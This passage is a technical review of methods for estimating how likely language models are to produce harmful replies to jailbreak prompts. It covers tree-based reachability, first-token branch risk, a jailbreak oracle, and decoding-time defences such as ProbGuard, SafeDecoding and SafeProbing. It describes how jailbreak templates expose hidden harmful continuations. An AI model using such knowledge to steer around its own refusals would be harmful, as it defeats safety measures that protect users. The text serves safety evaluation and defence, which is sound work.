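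The rule for pruning the tree comes from LLMChecker, a tool for model checking language models that Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) present in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. Model checking is a computer science technique that explores a system's possible states to establish whether, or how probably, it reaches a state of a given kind. The paper calculates, for example, the probability that a model continues a sentence about a player with words associated with men, or that it reproduces the opening of the novel *Lolita*, but it does not study jailbreaks. Over the next five tokens, the probability of a close match with the novel was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for the smaller Gemma-2B.

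In their experiments, the three most likely tokens covered more than 90% of the probability on average for the Gemma models, while Llama 2 needed more tokens. In a two-token test on Gemma-2B with α at 0.9, pruning the tree by lowering the limit from 32,000 tokens per step to nine reduced the number of states from 9,637 to 499 and changed the calculated probability from 0.005 to 0.004. But the size of the tree depends heavily on how widely a model spreads its probability. With up to 15 tokens per step over five steps, the tree for one short sentence had 94 states for Gemma-7B and about 255,000 for Mistral-7B. The Mistral calculation took more than 13 hours.

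Kapoor and colleagues made the procedure faster by processing all branches of the same length together, so a tree eight tokens deep takes eight rounds of computation. They also used a language model to judge harm, in place of the word counts and similarity scores used by Gross and colleagues. Neither change affects the maximum number of branches.

### Four models that refused everything

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test collection. With greedy decoding, none of the four models gave a harmful reply (an attack success rate of 0%). Their harmful reachability, apparently averaged over the requests, was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Mistral therefore assigned about a hundred times as much probability to harmful openings as Llama did.

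The differences among the three lower values mean little. If the judge mislabelled harmless openings as harmful, and their probabilities totalled 1%, that error alone would be larger than Llama's or Qwen's entire score. Mistral's value is too large for such an error to explain easily.

Eight tokens may also be too few to judge. They make up perhaps half a sentence, so a judge can tell whether the model has started to comply but has hardly any content to assess. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2 often stays safe even after the first five tokens of a harmful answer, so some openings that count towards harmful reachability would lead to a safe reply. A reply that begins with a refusing sentence and then turns harmful would not count.

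To check whether the short trees nevertheless predict what the models go on to write, Kapoor and colleagues took 30 of the requests and put each into 18 known jailbreak templates, which made 540 prompts per model. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt and had a different judge, a classifier from the HarmBench project, label them. Then they compared the two measures by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the prompts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

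| Model | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.716 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.733 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.611 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 0.79 |

The relationship also held after Kapoor and colleagues controlled for some requests and templates succeeding more often than others. Eight tokens therefore carry information about the rest of the reply, and the result does not depend on using the same judge for both measurements. Llama's weak rank correlation and strong linear correlation would fit a measure that picks out the few dangerous prompts well but orders the mostly safe ones poorly.

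This evidence has two gaps. All 540 prompts were jailbreak templates, so the correlations do not directly test the scores for plain requests, where the models differed most. Kapoor and colleagues also do not compare their tree with the obvious alternative of drawing 256 random eight-token openings and judging those. That sample would have no unknown part, and its standard error would be at most about 3 percentage points.

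### The risk behind each first token

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, examine only one branching point, the first token, but follow each branch much further. They take the 100 likeliest first tokens of a reply. For each one they fix that token, let the model finish the reply 100 times with its usual sampling, and have a judge label the results. The share of harmful replies estimates the branch risk:

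h(v) = P(J(Y) = 1 | x, Y₁ = v)

Here x is the prompt, v the first token, Y the whole reply and J the judge. Each reply can be up to 384 tokens long, so J is applied to far more than the opening. Zhou and Wang call a branch high-risk if at least half of its replies are harmful. The figure for a token applies only to the given prompt x.

They summarise the branches with two scores. The distributional harmfulness score is the average branch risk, weighted by the probability that the decoder picks each token. The average harmfulness score weights every branch equally. In the example at the start of this section, with one refusing and one complying branch, the weighted score is 0.22 and the unweighted score is (0.05 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.475. The weighted score estimates how often a user would receive a harmful reply, while the unweighted score measures how harmful the alternatives are, however unlikely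 the decoder is to choose them.

For the main comparison, Zhou and Wang used the 100 JailbreakBench requests in their plain form and selected those whose likeliest first token led to no harmful replies in the sample. They then checked whether any of the 100 first tokens was high-risk:

| Model | Requests with an apparently safe top token | Of these, requests with a high-risk branch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
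| Gemma 3 (12B) | 64 | 34 | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 94 | 64 | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27B) | 87 | 30 | 34.5% |

"Apparently" is necessary because a branch with a true 3% risk of a harmful reply would still produce none in 100 draws about one time in twenty. The shares also depend on how many tokens one checks, and can only rise as the check expands from the most likely token to the top 100.

A high-risk branch matters to an ordinary user only if the decoder might choose it. Zhou and Wang's models sampled with top-p set to 0.95, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw. When a few candidates for the first token hold nearly all the probability, the eightieth most likely token cannot be chosen. For Gemma 4 on plain requests, the unweighted score was 0.142, but the weighted score was only 0.0354, and the risk after the most likely token alone was 0.0351. On average, the other branches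 added almost nothing to the harm that users would see, even though 64 requests had a dangerous branch hidden behind an apparently safe one.

Such branches matter more when the usual decoder settings don't determine how the reply begins, for example when an operator raises the temperature or changes the trimming rule, or when an interface lets users write the first words of the reply. The unweighted score roughly indicates what could go wrong in these cases, although a real change of settings would not make all 100 tokens equally likely.

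The same data show whether a model still has safe openings available. In a simulation, Zhou and Wang lowered the logit of each first token in proportion to its estimated branch risk, so the decoder avoided dangerous openings. Over 900 jailbreak prompts per model, this reduced the average weighted score from 0.468 to 0.234 for Gemma 3, from 0.234 to 0.119 for Gemma 4 and from 0.079 to 0.010 for Qwen 3.8. The Gemma models had fewer safe openings left after a jailbreak, so choosing a different first token helped them less. Zhou and Wang present this as a diagnosis, not a usable defence, because the risks must be estimated first, which took 16 trial replies for each of 100 tokens.

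### Does a plain request show what a jailbreak could reach?

A model's score on a plain request describes its behaviour for that wording. An attacker, however, can change the wording. Kapoor and colleagues therefore define a second measure, generative-attack susceptibility. It is the highest harmful reachability among all the prompts that an attacker has tried:

GAS(q) = max {H(x₀), H(x₁), …, H(x_q)}

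Here x₀ is the plain request and q is the number of altered versions. With q = 0 the measure is simply the reachability of the plain request, and it can only rise as the attacker tries more prompts. For the 18 jailbreak templates, the results were:

| Model | Reachability, plain request | Highest reachability with 18 templates | Requests with any harmful sampled reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | 100% |
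| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | 76.7% |

Mistral had by far the most harmful probability on plain requests, but both Qwen models overtook it when the requests were put in jailbreak templates. On plain requests Qwen looked nearly as safe as Llama, but with the templates it scored about six times as high. Someone judging jailbreak resistance by the plain scores would have been right about Llama but would have badly overestimated Qwen's resistance.

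The order of Qwen and Mistral is somewhat uncertain, because pruning may account for part of Mistral's lower score. A bounded score can't exceed the probability that remains in the tree, and a model that spreads its probability over more tokens loses more of it to the unknown state. The sampled replies can't confirm the order, because all three models gave at least one harmful reply to every request, out of 1,800 replies per request (100 for each of 18 templates). But pruning can't explain Qwen's rise from 0.004 to about 0.91, which shows that a model with a low plain score can still be unsafe.

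Zhou and Wang provide evidence about why this happens. They looked at jailbreak prompts after which the likeliest first token was high-risk and checked the status of the same token after the plain request:

| Model | Cases | Already high-risk | Among the top 100, but not high-risk | Not among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 416 | 18.8% | 38.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 209 | 13.4% | 11.0% | 75.6% |
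| Qwen 3.8 | 67 | 10.4% | 56.7% | 32.8% |

In more than 80% of cases for every model, the plain request would not have revealed the dangerous opening, because the jailbreak had either made a harmless opening dangerous or introduced a token that had been very unlikely before. Plain requests can have hidden harmful branches, but these jailbreaks mostly worked in other ways.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request, without any attack, changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They conclude that an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to behaviour in use. Estimates for a whole set of requests were more informative. From these, they could use extreme value theory to predict the average and worst risk on requests outside the set.

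The plain-request measures are thus best suited to estimating the risk from repeated use, when many people send similar requests or one person asks again. They are much less useful for judging susceptibility to jailbreaks. Within one model, the requests with the most hidden harm may still be the easiest to jailbreak, but neither Kapoor and colleagues nor Zhou and Wang report testing this directly.

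### Asking only whether a harmful reply exists

Some safety decisions need a yes or no instead of a probability. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) define the jailbreak oracle problem: given a model, a prompt, a decoding method and a judge, does any harmful reply have a probability of at least a chosen threshold?

A fixed threshold would not work, because the probability of any particular text shrinks with its length. If each token had a probability of 0.8, a reply of 100 tokens would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, although nothing in it was unusual. Lin and colleagues therefore let the threshold shrink as well:

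τ(n) = ε × Lₙ

Lₙ is the average probability that the model assigns to the first n tokens of its own sampled replies. The search looks for harmful replies whose probability is at least ε times Lₙ. If Lₙ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 tokens and ε is 10⁻⁴, the search would consider any 100-token reply with a probability of at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Lin and colleagues' program searches the tree of possible replies and returns "yes", "no" or "timeout". A "yes" comes with the harmful reply itself, which anyone can check. A "no" means that the search finished without finding one, and a "timeout" means that it ran out of time. A "no" is much weaker evidence than a "yes" because, as they caution, it is definitive only for the search they ran and does not prove that no harmful reply exists.

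In an early version of their paper, they searched for harmful replies to 90 prompts, with ε at 10⁻⁴ and a limit of 25 minutes per prompt. For Llama 2, the answer was yes for 5.6% of prompts and no for 93.3%, and 1.1% timed out. For Qwen 3, it was yes for 31.1% and no for 18.9%, and half of the searches timed out. The true share of "yes" answers for Qwen 3 could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 81%, even if every "no" was correct. The decoding method also affected the answers. In some cases, switching Llama 3 from top-p to top-k sampling raised the share of "yes" answers from under 30% to nearly 100%, because top-k always leaves a fixed number of tokens available, even very unlikely ones.

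The same version wrongly describes an ε of 10⁻⁴ as meaning that a harmful reply could appear once in every 10,000 generations. The threshold compares one exact text with another, and in the example above a reply at the threshold would appear about once in 50 trillion generations. Many similar harmful replies might together be far more common, but the oracle does not add up their probabilities.

The oracle can therefore return "yes" when harmful reachability is low and "no" when it is high. If a model has one harmful reply just above the threshold and hardly any other harmful probability, the oracle returns "yes" even though reachability is close to zero. If a model has a million slightly different harmful replies, each below the threshold but together making up a fifth of the probability, the oracle returns "no" even though one in five sampled replies would be harmful.

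### Judges and computing costs

Each of these figures is the probability that a judge assigns a particular label, so it depends on the judge. Zhou and Wang count a reply as harmful if it tries to comply, even if its content is vague, wrong or useless. That suits a study of whether refusal training holds, but it gives higher figures than counting only replies that would be of practical help to a criminal. Their judge is also a compressed version of Qwen 3.8, the model that came out safest in their comparison. Kapoor and colleagues likewise used Qwen2.5-7B to judge openings from all four models, including its own. Either judge may have been lenient towards replies in its own style, so a comparison between models would be more convincing with a judge from outside the group.

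The most informative measurements of individual branches also require the most computation. Zhou and Wang generated up to 10,000 replies per prompt, or as many as 30 million across three models, 100 requests and ten versions of each request. They describe their current method as unsuitable for large-scale benchmarks. A tester who only wants the overall probability of harm can estimate it from 100 ordinary sampled replies, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

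Bounded continuation analysis takes much less work at eight tokens, with at most 255 next-token distributions to calculate and 256 openings to judge. But the maximum number of openings doubles with each further token. At 20 tokens, there could be more than a million, and the guaranteed coverage, where the guarantee applies, would fall from 92% to 82%. Random sampling, with or without the correction that Angell and colleagues use, is more practical for measuring harm in replies of ordinary length because the number of tokens to generate grows only in proportion to the length of the reply.

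## Can early probabilities predict and stop an unsafe reply?

Sampling whole replies or adding up branches takes too long while a user is waiting. Huang and colleagues' system, ProbGuard, does the sampling during training instead. The researchers estimate the risk of many unfinished replies by sampling, then train a second model to predict those estimates from the next-token probabilities at the start of a reply. In use, the second model makes one quick prediction, and the operator can stop the reply if the predicted risk is too high.

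Three other defences use token probabilities. SafeDecoding and LightDefense change the probabilities to make a refusal more likely, and SafeProbing measures how likely the model is to label its own text unethical.

### Learning the risk from sampled endings

ProbGuard's training starts with 3,000 harmful prompts from the PKU, WildGuard and SEval collections. For each prompt, the model that ProbGuard will monitor writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply. Sixteen endings of up to 512 tokens each are then sampled at temperature 1, and the share that are harmful becomes the risk label. Even with only one opening per prompt, this requires 48,000 endings and up to about 25 million tokens.

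To make labelling practical, Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, CalibEval. On 1,000 replies from PKU, it matched the collection's labels 94.3% of the time and took 4.9 seconds, compared with 79.1% and 36 minutes for GPT-5. Of the replies that PKU labels safe, GPT-5 called 41% harmful and CalibEval called 6% harmful. CalibEval may just be closer to PKU's conventions, so these results don't prove that GPT-5 is the worse judge. ProbGuard predicts harm as CalibEval defines it, so a stricter judge would give higher risks.

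ProbGuard reads the user's prompt and one list of numbers for each token position in the reply. To produce that list, it starts from the 50 likeliest tokens and their rescaled probabilities. Because models divide text into tokens differently, it converts each of the 50 back to text and divides the text again in its own way. It then looks up the embedding of each token, the list of numbers that represents the token inside ProbGuard, and averages the embeddings if one token has become several. The final step is an average weighted by probability:

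z = Σⱼ pⱼ eⱼ

Here pⱼ is the rescaled probability of token j and eⱼ is its embedding. If each embedding had only two numbers, (1, 0) for "Sorry" and (0, 1) for "Sure", probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would give (0.7, 0.3).

The formula doesn't include which token the decoder picked. ProbGuard can often infer that token from the probabilities at the next position, which depend on it, but this doesn't work for the last position. If "Sorry" and "Sure" were both likely at that position, ProbGuard could not determine which one the reply contains. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it always picks the most likely token.

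ProbGuard itself is a retrained Qwen3 model, in versions with 8, 4 and 0.6 billion parameters. Training minimises

L = −[C̃ ln Ĉ + (1 − C̃) ln(1 − Ĉ)]

where C̃ is the risk label and Ĉ is the predicted risk. For any label, this loss is smallest when the prediction equals it.

Labels based on 16 samples are noisy. If the true risk is 1%, the label will be zero 85% of the time. The errors average out over many similar replies, so the model can still learn that the risk is about 1%. Averaging may not be enough when harm is much rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that around ten samples per prompt will not reveal an unsafe reply with a probability of one in a million, and that a classifier trained on such data can miss the risk altogether. Using 16 samples per starting point leaves nearly the same problem.

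### Two scores for a forecast

Huang and colleagues score ProbGuard's predictions in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the risk label:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (C̃ᵢ − Ĉᵢ)²

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the predictions into ten ranges, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each range b, it takes the difference between the average label and the average prediction, and weights it by the share of replies in that range:

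ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average label − average prediction|

Zero is the best possible value for both. Suppose four replies have risk labels of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two forecasters predict their risks:

| Predicted risks | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.15 |

The forecaster in the top row is perfectly calibrated, since half of the replies with a predicted risk of 50% are harmful, but its predictions do not help an operator choose which replies to stop. The other forecaster has a higher ECE but identifies the harmful replies. A low ECE therefore means only that the predicted risks are right on average.

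Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold. If an operator considers a harmful reply nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the sensible threshold is a risk of 10%, where stopping and continuing have equal expected harm (0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 9). This works only if, on the operator's own traffic, 10% of replies with a predicted risk of 10% would be harmful.

### Calibration on three models

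The main comparison used 1,000 new prompts from each of the three collections and the first ten tokens of each reply. Huang and colleagues compared the largest version of ProbGuard with 13 other methods. In each column for other methods, the table gives the best score that any of them reached:

| Target model | Prompts | Brier, ProbGuard | Brier, best other method | ECE, ProbGuard | ECE, best other method |
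|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PKU | 0.014 | 0.115 | 0.025 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 0.022 | 0.117 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-8B | SEval | 0.056 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3-8B | PKU | 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.028 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | WildGuard | 0.033 | 0.084 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3-8B | SEval | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Gemma-2-9B | PKU | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
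| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SEval | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.060 |

ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine settings and the lowest ECE in eight. ShieldHead, a classifier that uses the model's hidden states, had a slightly lower ECE for Llama on SEval, so the paper's claim that ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine settings is not quite right.

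The predictions are good in absolute terms too. For Qwen on PKU, Huang and colleagues compared labels based on 16 samples with labels based on 128 and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.071. Squaring that shows that even perfect predictions of the true risk would have a Brier score of about 0.005. ProbGuard scored 0.014. The difference of 0.009 corresponds to a typical error of about 9 or 10 percentage points.

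ProbGuard's lead over the other methods is harder to interpret. A forecaster that always predicted 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5, so its Brier score could not exceed 0.25. Yet for Qwen on PKU, Llama Guard scored 0.40 and a simple probe of the hidden states scored 0.55. Scores worse than a constant guess suggest that these detectors were performing a different task from the one tested. Llama Guard's developers, for example, did not design it to predict how an unfinished reply will end. Only ProbGuard was trained on the sampled risk labels, with prompts from the same collections and the same judge as the test.

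A fairer comparison would at least recalibrate the other detectors on those labels. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that temperature scaling, which divides a guardrail's logits by a constant, made its confidence more accurate. Temperature scaling would probably lower the other detectors' ECE, but it would not help them rank replies better, because dividing by a constant leaves the order unchanged.

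The scores for Gemma should also be compared with those of a forecaster that always predicts zero, but the paper does not report this comparison. Several methods scored well on Gemma, probably because it refused most of the requests. If almost all the risk labels are close to zero, always predicting zero gets a good Brier score.

### How much do the probabilities add to the text?

Huang and colleagues also trained a version of ProbGuard that reads only the tokens the target model chose, without the probabilities of the alternatives. They used Qwen3-8B as the target during training and then tested both versions on PKU prompts with all three models:

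| Target model | Brier, chosen tokens only | Brier, probabilities | ECE, chosen tokens only | ECE, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0159 | 0.0141 | 0.0179 | 0.0249 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0286 | 0.0227 | 0.0409 | 0.0275 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0055 | 0.0043 | 0.0058 | 0.0070 |

The probabilities lowered the Brier score by 11% on Qwen, 21% on Llama and 22% on Gemma. But the version that read only the chosen tokens had a lower ECE on Qwen and Gemma. The paper does not report repeated training runs, so differences this small might not recur.

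The text-only version also beat every other method by a wide margin. On Qwen, the best other method had a Brier score of 0.115, compared with 0.016 for ProbGuard with text alone and 0.014 with probabilities added. Text alone accounts for 98% of ProbGuard's improvement over the best other method on Qwen, 91% on Llama and 79% on Gemma. These results suggest that most of ProbGuard's success comes from training on sampled risk labels, although Huang and colleagues attribute it to the output probabilities.

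It makes sense that the probabilities add little. When a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the weighted average is almost the same as that token's embedding, so the two versions receive nearly the same input. Their inputs differ noticeably only where the model was undecided. The larger gains on Llama and Gemma may mean that probabilities help ProbGuard with models not used in its training.

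ProbGuard also uses the user's prompt, and Huang and colleagues did not test a version that reads the prompt alone. Reading 20 tokens of the reply instead of 5 improved the largest version's Brier score only from 0.0174 to 0.0157. Most of the information ProbGuard uses must therefore come from the prompt and the first five tokens, but the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

A third version, which used hidden states, had a Brier score of 0.089 on Qwen, much worse than the other two. The model computes its probabilities from its hidden states, so the problem is probably how that version was designed or trained.

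### Stopping a reply after ten tokens

In a test of ProbGuard as a defence, Huang and colleagues used six kinds of attack on Qwen3-8B. For each attack they took 100 requests from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench, another standard collection of harmful requests. ProbGuard read the probabilities of the first ten tokens and stopped the reply if the predicted risk exceeded a threshold. GPT-5 judged the results:

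| Defence | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83% | 37.83% |
| Llama Guard | 3.67% | 1.17% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.83% | 2.83% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.83% | 0.67% |

The largest version of ProbGuard let through 9 harmful replies in 1,200 attempts, and Llama Guard let through 29. Llama Guard stopped most of the attacks despite very poor calibration scores, so a detector can help stop unsafe replies without giving accurate probabilities. The test did not include the text-only version of ProbGuard, so it doesn't show whether reading the probabilities prevents any additional attacks.

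Huang and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for harmless prompts. Without one, these results mean little, because a system that stopped every reply would have an attack success rate of zero. They chose the threshold by maximising the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but they did this on held-out PKU data, which does not show how the threshold would work on ordinary requests. The halting rule based on crossing time shows that false positives can depend on a prompt's format, since it stopped no plain harmless queries but 46% of harmless queries in jailbreak format.

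Another detector, SentGuard, checks a reply at the end of each sentence. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that it caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences and had a false-positive rate of 7.41%. At those rates, if one reply in a thousand were harmful, SentGuard would raise about 80 false alarms for every harmful reply it caught. ProbGuard might do better or worse.

In the notes released with the software, Huang and colleagues advise operators to choose a threshold using their own validation data and to check finished replies as well in high-risk uses. They evaluated ProbGuard mainly in English. The example in the notes uses the 20 most likely tokens at each step instead of 50.

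The largest version of ProbGuard took 36.4 seconds to assess 1,000 unfinished replies, and the smallest took 12.8. That is fast enough to use during a conversation, but the operator has to keep a second model in memory. The largest version is about as big as Qwen3-8B, one of the models it monitors.

### SafeDecoding

An operator can also change the probabilities before the decoder picks a token. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observe in *SafeDecoding* that words such as "Sorry" often remain among the most likely first tokens even when a jailbreak succeeds. Their method uses a second copy of the model to raise the probability of those words.

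They call this copy the expert. To train it, they gave the original model 36 harmful requests, kept the replies that GPT-4 recognised as refusals, and trained the copy on them. For the first two tokens of every reply, both versions calculate their next-token probabilities. SafeDecoding goes down both lists of likely tokens until they have at least five tokens in common, then gives each shared token the value

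P = p + α(p′ − p)

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's and α sets the strength. The method rescales the values to add up to one, and uses ordinary decoding from the third token onward.

At α = 1 the formula gives the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which makes it 3p′ − 2p, so a token's value rises with its probability under the expert and falls with its probability under the original model. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the expert gives them 0.45 and 0.4. "Sure" is more likely under both, but the combined values are 0.15 for "Sure" and 0.8 for "Sorry", so SafeDecoding chooses "Sorry". When the two models give the same probabilities, as they should on harmless requests, the formula leaves them unchanged. It can also produce negative values, which cannot be probabilities. This isn't a problem for greedy decoding, which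 the main experiments used, because it needs only the largest value.

On Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding cut the success rates of six attacks from 40–100% to at most 9%. On the chat version of Llama 2, which already resisted most of these attacks, none succeeded more than 4% of the time. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Generating each token took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

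The success rates come from a judge that searches for refusal phrases, which SafeDecoding is designed to produce. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 31 of 250 replies began with a refusal and then complied. Such a judge would count these replies as safe, and they make up 12% of the sample, although Xu and colleagues call them rare. GPT-4's ratings are somewhat reassuring, because the average harmfulness on Vicuna was at most 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5 under each attack.

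SafeDecoding has given little protection against newer attacks. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained new experts for two more recent models and tried seven attacks, using Llama Guard to judge the replies. The share of safe replies rose only from 31.0% to 32.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 19.3% on Mistral-7B. An expert trained on 36 plain requests may not refuse a well-disguised one, and if the expert and the original model are both likely to comply, the formula has no refusal to strengthen.

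### LightDefense

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, avoid training an expert. They take 26 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and calculate the average next-token distribution over the first few tokens of each kind of reply. Subtracting the harmful average from the refusing one gives every token a shift:

D = P⁺ − P⁻

The shift D is positive for words such as "sorry" and negative for words such as "sure". For the first three tokens of a new reply, LightDefense adds α × D to the model's probabilities, where α is the strength of the shift, and applies softmax to the result. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 and a D of −0.3, and "Sorry" has a probability of 0.1 and a D of +0.4, then α = 4 gives totals of −0.3 for "Sure" and 1.7 for "Sorry". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88.

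The paper also gives a second formula, which multiplies each probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α. The two formulas are not equivalent, although the paper presents them that way. At α = 0, the second leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 unchanged, but the first changes them to 0.69 and 0.31, so anyone who samples from the result needs to know which formula to use.

The strength depends on how uncertain the model is about the prompt. Yang and colleagues alter the prompt in several ways, for example by paraphrasing it, and compare the answers. The uncertainty U is 1 minus their average similarity. If U is above 0.6, α is zero and the reply goes ahead as usual. Otherwise,

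α = 4 × exp(0.6 − U)

This gives 4 at U = 0.6 and 7.3 at U = 0, so uncertainty mainly turns the defence on or off. The measure differs from the entropy of the next-token distribution, because a model may spread probability over several first words and still give similar answers to every version of a prompt. In Yang and colleagues' data, uncertainty was lower for more harmful prompts, with a correlation of −0.86. They suggest that harmful requests tend to use specific, unambiguous language.

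To measure over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests, they used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

| Measure | No defence | SafeDecoding | LightDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, attack success | 100% | 4% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, attack success | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, attack success | 88% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepInception, attack success | 100% | 0% | 0% |
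| SAP30, attack success | 83% | 9% | 2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 97.8% | 92.2% | 96.2% |

Yang and colleagues' attack results for SafeDecoding, including the average harmfulness scores, are identical to those Xu and colleagues published, even though the two papers describe different ways of scoring harmfulness. Yang and colleagues probably copied the figures, so the methods in their table may not have been tested under the same conditions. The judge again searched for refusal phrases.

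When Yang and colleagues fixed the strength of the shift instead of letting it depend on uncertainty, Vicuna answered only 62.2% of the harmless prompts. The shift alone makes the model refuse too much, and the uncertainty check spares most harmless requests. That check needs answers to several altered prompts before the reply can begin. Yang and colleagues report that LightDefense increases the time per token by only 1%, but this measurement may leave out the preparation, so the total wait could increase by considerably more.

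### SafeProbing

Zhao and colleagues noticed that models sometimes add a warning after giving a harmful answer. Their method, SafeProbing, checks for such a warning while the model is still writing. At random points, it takes the unfinished reply, adds the words "Note that this is" and calculates how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees the added words.

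The score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in that phrase:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

SafeProbing stops the reply and gives a standard refusal if L is below 2, meaning the geometric mean probability per token is above about 0.135. Suppose the phrase has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 after a harmful passage. L is then 0.80, so SafeProbing stops the reply. After a passage about cooking, the probabilities might be 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.05. L is then 4.30, so the reply continues.

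The timing of the check matters because the score can recover after a harmful passage. In one reply about identity theft, L was 4.37 after the introduction, fell to 0.16 once the reply gave concrete instructions, and rose to 5.29 after a responsible-sounding conclusion, so checking only the finished reply would have missed the harm. For one attack on Qwen2.5-7B, 28.8% of replies were safe with a single check at the end, little more than the 26.7% without any defence. Checking at 5% of the tokens raised this to 93.1%, and checking at 20% raised it to 96.0%.

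The original model writes the reply, and a lightly retrained copy calculates the score. Zhao and colleagues trained the copy on about 1,000 examples to give the warning a higher probability after harmful text and a lower one after harmless text. With checks at 20% of the tokens, the share of safe replies across seven attacks rose from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B.

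Most of the protection existed before the extra training. On three of the attacks against Qwen, the untrained version kept 90.3% of replies safe, compared with 93.1% after training. Training also reduced the number of harmless XSTest prompts that the models wrongly refused, from 23 to 18 for Qwen and from 17 to 11 for Mistral. If the test included all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts, the trained versions wrongly refused 7.2% and 4.4%. These prompts have alarming subjects, but neither they nor the ordinary instructions that Zhao and colleagues also tried are in jailbreak format.

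The right threshold depends heavily on the wording of the warning. During one attack on the original Qwen model, the average score was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" but 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". With a threshold of 2, the second phrase would rarely have stopped a reply. A warning about illegality may also be a poor fit for some kinds of harm, such as dangerous but legal medical advice. Results also varied between models. Against one hard-to-detect attack, the trained version kept 99% of Mistral's replies safe but only 61% of GLM-4-9B's.

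Unlike ProbGuard, SafeProbing usually has to wait until harmful text has begun. Checking 20% of tokens made replies take 48% longer, and checking 5% made them take 12% longer. At 5%, a run of 50 tokens has about an 8% chance of going entirely unchecked. Unless the system holds back some of the text, users could therefore see a harmful passage before SafeProbing stops the reply.

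## Is an uncertain model easier to jailbreak?

LightDefense treats certainty as a warning sign, because its developers found that models answer harmful prompts more consistently than harmless ones. Other researchers report the opposite, that a model hesitates when a jailbreak is working. Both can be right, because entropy measures hesitation and not its direction. Suppose a model has only two options, refusing and complying. If it refuses with probability 0.9, its entropy is

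−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats

and a model that complies with probability 0.9 has exactly the same entropy. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) Entropy becomes informative once an observer knows which way the model leans. For a model that leans towards refusing, a rise from 0.325 to 0.611 nats means that the chance of compliance has gone from 10% to 30%. For a model that leans towards complying, the same rise means that it has become safer.

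Entropy can also be high for reasons unrelated to whether the model refuses or complies. A model that will always refuse, but is equally likely to begin with "Sorry", "I" or "Unfortunately", has an entropy of 1.10 nats at the first token.

This question can be asked across models (are uncertain models jailbroken more often than confident ones?) or within one model (is it less certain when an attack succeeds?). Nearly all the evidence is about the second version, since it comes from comparing replies by the same model.

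### Uncertainty under attack

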